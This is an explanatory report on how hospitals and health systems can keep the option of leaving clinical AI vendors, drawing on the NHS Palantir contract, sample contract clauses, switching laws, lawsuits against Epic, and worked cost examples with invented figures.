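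In the open letter *New Health Secretary Yvette Cooper*, the campaign group Foxglove urged the government to use it. The letter says that many hospital trusts have been slow to adopt the platform because they don't find it useful, and that the British Medical Association has told doctors to limit their use of it. Many of the objections concern Palantir's politics and military work more than its software. But in June, Constantin's (2026) *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* reported that MPs had also called reliance on the company a weakness. NHS England and Palantir reply that the platform is improving services and that the contract has safeguards against lock-in.

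On November 16, 2026, health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would keep Palantir until 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and warned against being locked into any single technology. A new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith didn't say whether Palantir may bid. Palantir welcomed the decision. Foxglove's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) called it a possible step forward that still gives the company two more years.

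Ministers may think the platform is worth having, so the extension doesn't prove that the NHS is locked in. The dates are better evidence. If a tender takes 18 months, NHS England would have had to start one by September 2025, halfway through the first term, to have a successor chosen by March 2027. Otherwise, using the break clause meant switching the platform off with nothing to replace it. The new timetable is also tight, because a tender that starts in December 2027 would end in June 2029, about three months after a two-year extension runs out, and the data would still have to be moved. NHS England may be able to extend again, since the contract can run for seven years in all, but a break date is of little use unless somebody starts looking for a replacement well before it.

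### AI tools that hospitals did drop

Some hospitals have left AI vendors. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* collects answers from executives at eight health systems, half of whom had dropped an AI tool. FMOL Health in Louisiana found that an AI billing tool was much harder to install than the vendor had said, and ended the contract before the tool went live. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, dropped a commercial documentation tool over security and privacy concerns and built its own.

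Baptist Health South Florida came closest to having a safety problem. Its AI guide for patients suggested urgent or emergency care in 90% of cases when more suitable options were available. Fewer than 100 patients a month used the guide, so few people would have noticed its removal.

The retired tools seem to have been mostly stand-alone, and none of the executives described removing a tool supplied by their EHR vendor. Mahaska Health in Iowa gave up its separate AI pilots partly because Epic was likely to offer the same functions, and MUSC Health in South Carolina switched from a small vendor's tool to Epic's at the last moment. Eight answers to a trade magazine are weak evidence, but they fit the view that hospitals can leave stand-alone products fairly easily. They also show that leaving a small vendor can increase a hospital's dependence on a large one.

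### What the contract has to state

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) is the fullest current source of model clauses. The council, an American industry coalition, wrote it for hospitals and other health care organisations. The guide's contributors include people from hospitals and from device makers such as BD and Philips. The *Essential Checklist* from Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm, is a two-page list for hospitals' legal teams. Neither is legal advice, and a vendor can refuse any of the terms.

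A hospital first needs the right to suspend a tool on the day it suspects danger, using its own reasonable judgement, and to pause fees and any minimum-use commitments. The council's sample termination clause is too slow for this because it requires 90 days' notice to leave for convenience, or 30 days' notice of a breach that the vendor has not put right. The invented hospital would admit 1,500 patients in those 30 days. A right that depends on a breach also fails if dataset shift makes the tool dangerous while the vendor is doing everything it promised. And if the tool is sold in a bundle at a single price, there may be no separate fee to pause.

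The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that vendors give 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches. The vendor should supply release notes and a test copy, and restore the old version if the new one performs worse. The hospital may delay or reject an update. These are good terms, but 30 days is short when one clinician can need more than four weeks to check the clinical notes a new version writes. The vendor may also be unable to keep its promise. If it rents its model from OpenAI, for example, it can't delay that model's retirement. The council recommends at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a product ends, and a hospital should ask whether the vendor has the same promise from its model provider.

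Access to logs and past outputs has to include every raw score, even those too low to trigger an alert, along with the model version and time. The contract should also let the hospital order the vendor to stop deleting data as soon as anyone suspects a fault. Terms meant to protect privacy can undermine these protections. Under the council's model terms, a departing hospital gets its data back within 30 days, and the vendor then destroys its own copies, including backups and logs. If the hospital hasn't checked the export by then, the only evidence of whom the tool harmed may be lost.

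A hospital can easily lose the right to test a tool and publish the results by accident. The council's sample confidentiality clause covers "performance benchmarks" and suggests keeping them secret for five years after the contract ends. A hospital could argue that it owns its own measurements, but its lawyers might well advise it not to publish. The sample terms protect reports to regulators but not warnings to other hospitals, and Epic's other customers learned of problems with its sepsis model through a published test. American law bars makers of certified record software from silencing customers about their experience of it, but that rule doesn't cover companies that sell only AI tools. The contract should therefore state that the hospital may publish its results and share them with other customers.

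The council's sample provides for data export in common formats such as CSV or FHIR at no extra charge. Such an export can still be useless if nobody explains what the columns mean, so the clause should require documentation and a trial export every year. The sample also gives the hospital ownership of any custom model trained on its data, but the hospital can't move a custom version of somebody else's general-purpose model, because it won't run without the original. Templates and saved prompts are easier to move, provided that the clause names them.

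Fujitsu's doubled charges are the best argument for a clause requiring the vendor to help during exit. If the hospital wants, the vendor should have to keep the tool running at the old price until the replacement works. The council's sample offers up to 40 hours of transition help, or one person's work for a week. That may be enough for a stand-alone risk score but not for a tool whose output several other functions use.

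The council's sample is weakest on liability. It caps what the vendor can owe, with exceptions for privacy and security breaches, infringement of intellectual property, and gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Patient harm from an ordinary error is not an exception, although the council itself warns against inappropriately capping damages for such harm. A separate clause makes the vendor cover third-party claims about the AI's output, but only if the hospital used the tool properly. A vendor could argue that a doctor who signed a faulty draft had not used it properly. Epstein Becker Green notes that most AI vendors disclaim any warranty of accuracy, and advises hospitals to match the cap to the clinical risk. A higher cap doesn't help much, however, if the vendor is a start-up without the money to pay.

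### Leaving in year two

The numbers in this example are invented. The hospital buys its sepsis alert from a third party for five years at $300,000 a year. After eighteen months, it finds a fault that the vendor can't repair. A replacement costs the same each year, plus $250,000 to connect and test.

| Extra cost of leaving, compared with staying | No safety exit | Safety exit |
|---|---|---|
| Old vendor's fees for the last 42 months | $1,050,000 | $0 |
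| Data export | $40,000 | $0 |
| Connecting and testing the replacement | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | $1,340,000 | $250,000 |

The safety exit clause removes about four-fifths of the switching cost. It also gives the vendor a reason to repair the tool quickly, because without the clause the vendor collects $1,050,000 whether or not it does.

A fee that the hospital owes either way shouldn't affect whether it keeps the tool on, but a fee that stops during a suspension frees money for the fallback. Suppose the repair will take 100 days, and the hospital has to hire agency nurses for 15 of the 75 daily hours of hand scoring, at $50 an hour. The nurses cost $75,000 and pausing the fee saves about $82,000, so suspension under the safety clause doesn't increase the hospital's total spending.

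Suppose also that managers will spend up to $10,000 to prevent one late treatment. In the earlier example, keeping the tool caused a harm of 10 + 9*p* per 1,000 admissions, where *p* is the probability of a fault, and good hand scoring caused 15. Over 5,000 admissions, suspension therefore prevents 45*p* − 25 late treatments. The hospital suspends when

10,000 × (45*p* − 25) > net cost of suspending

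The contract clause changes a clinical decision, even if nobody involved mentions money. Without the clause, the net cost is $75,000 and the hospital waits until it is 72% sure of a fault before acting. The clause lowers that threshold to 54%, close to the 56% that is best for patients.

Vendors can fairly object that at 54% the hospital suspends slightly too readily, and that a hospital that regrets its purchase might claim a safety concern to stop paying. The contract could require a written finding from the hospital's safety committee, and let the vendor recover the paused fees if an independent reviewer decides there was no reasonable ground for concern. The reviewer should base the decision on what the hospital knew at the time, because a hospital that had to pay whenever the tool turned out to be sound would again have a reason to delay suspending it.

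### Rules that lower the cost of switching

Some of these rights come from law, so a hospital doesn't have to bargain for them. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 forbids information blocking, which means unreasonably interfering with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. EHR vendors face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law helps a hospital get patients' data out of a record system or into a rival's tool. It less clearly covers raw scores that no clinician saw, and it gives nobody a right to the model itself.

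The rules also have exceptions, one of which lets an EHR vendor refuse some requests from outside companies to change data in the record, as a note-writing tool must do. ONC proposed removing that exception in December 2025, but its HTI-5 final rule left the information-blocking changes undecided. A company planning a rival to Epic's note-writer still can't be sure how far the law will help it.

The European Union goes further for cloud software. Since September 12, 2025, its Data Act has let customers switch providers on no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running in the meantime. Until January 12, 2027, it may charge only what the switch costs it, and after that date it may not charge for switching at all.

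This would give a European hospital several of the clauses above without negotiation, but the Act doesn't clearly forbid a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so the invented hospital might still owe part of its $1,050,000. Services built mainly for one customer are also exempt from some of the duties. Two months' notice is too slow in an emergency, so a hospital also needs its own right to suspend use.

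Open interfaces reduce the technical work of switching vendors. With SMART on FHIR, a standard way of running outside apps inside a record system, a hospital can in principle replace one company's tool with another's. A related standard, CDS Hooks, lets an outside service return advice at a set moment, such as when a doctor opens a chart. Reading data from the record through these interfaces is generally easier than writing data back to it, and two models that use the same interface are not necessarily equivalent.

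### The cases against Epic

Three lawsuits test whether Epic has made switching harder than the law allows. Particle Health, which retrieves patient records, sued in September 2024, alleging that Epic cut off some of Particle's customers to protect a competing product for insurers. Epic replied that it was protecting privacy, because some of those customers had obtained records by falsely claiming to treat patients. In September 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed parts of the case but let central monopoly claims go ahead.

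CureIS, which sells data software for managed-care programmes, sued Epic in May 2025, alleging that it pressed shared customers to follow an "Epic-first" policy and obstructed CureIS's access to their data. Hospital executives use the phrase approvingly, so the dispute is partly about whether they chose the policy or Epic imposed it. Texas sued Epic in December 2025, accusing it of using its control of records to shut out competitors and of restricting parents' access to their children's records. Epic denies holding back competition and points to the large volume of records its customers exchange with other systems. It says doctors and health systems, not Epic, decide what parents can see.

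None of these cases concerns an unsafe AI tool, and the accusations are unproven. Richwine and colleagues' finding on third-party AI in Epic hospitals gives Epic some support, but it doesn't show how easily a hospital could replace one of Epic's own tools. Antitrust cases also take years, which is too long for a hospital with a faulty alert to wait.

### Keeping a second supplier ready

A hospital's surest way to keep the option of leaving a vendor is to have a working alternative. The FDA could drop Claude from Elsa because staff already had a second model, and Västra Götaland could return to its old systems because they still worked. Keeping an alternative ready costs money every year, though, and in most years the hospital won't need it.

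Suppose the invented hospital has a second sepsis tool, connected and tested, that can take over on the day the first one fails. If the repair takes 100 days, the harm would equal about 53 late treatments with the second tool and 75 with good hand scoring, a difference of 22.5. If a serious fault occurs once in 20 years on average, the second tool would prevent about 1.1 late treatments a year. The standby prices below are also invented.

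| | Admissions a day | Standby cost a year | Late treatments prevented a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rural hospital | 5 | $60,000 | 0.11 | $533,000 |
| The invented hospital | 50 | $150,000 | 1.1 | $133,000 |
| System of ten such hospitals | 500 | $400,000 | 11 | $36,000 |

On these figures, a second sepsis alert is not worth keeping, because it would cost more than the $10,000 managers would spend to prevent a late treatment. Practising hand scoring is much cheaper. The case for a second tool is stronger when there is no manual fallback, as when AI has replaced the second reader of mammograms. Without hand scoring, the second sepsis tool would prevent about twice as much harm, and the ten-hospital system would pay roughly $17,000 for each late treatment prevented. That is still above the limit, but close enough that a higher rate of faults could bring it below.

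A second supplier makes more sense for the underlying model. A vendor whose note-writer can run on either of two general-purpose models spreads the cost over all its customers. The hospital has to check the notes from both and confirm that the two models really are different. More suppliers also mean more connections to maintain. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in the NHS* (2020) warned that England's goals of attracting more technology companies and having systems that share data easily could conflict.

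Small hospitals have the least bargaining power and the highest cost per patient. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that they focus on a basic set of questions for vendors. They could also buy jointly and share a lawyer, a validation team and perhaps a standby tool. Joint buying can go wrong, as it did in England's programme, where the Department held the contracts and the hospitals that used the systems had no direct agreement with the companies that ran them. A joint contract for clinical AI should give each hospital the right to suspend the tool without first asking the others.
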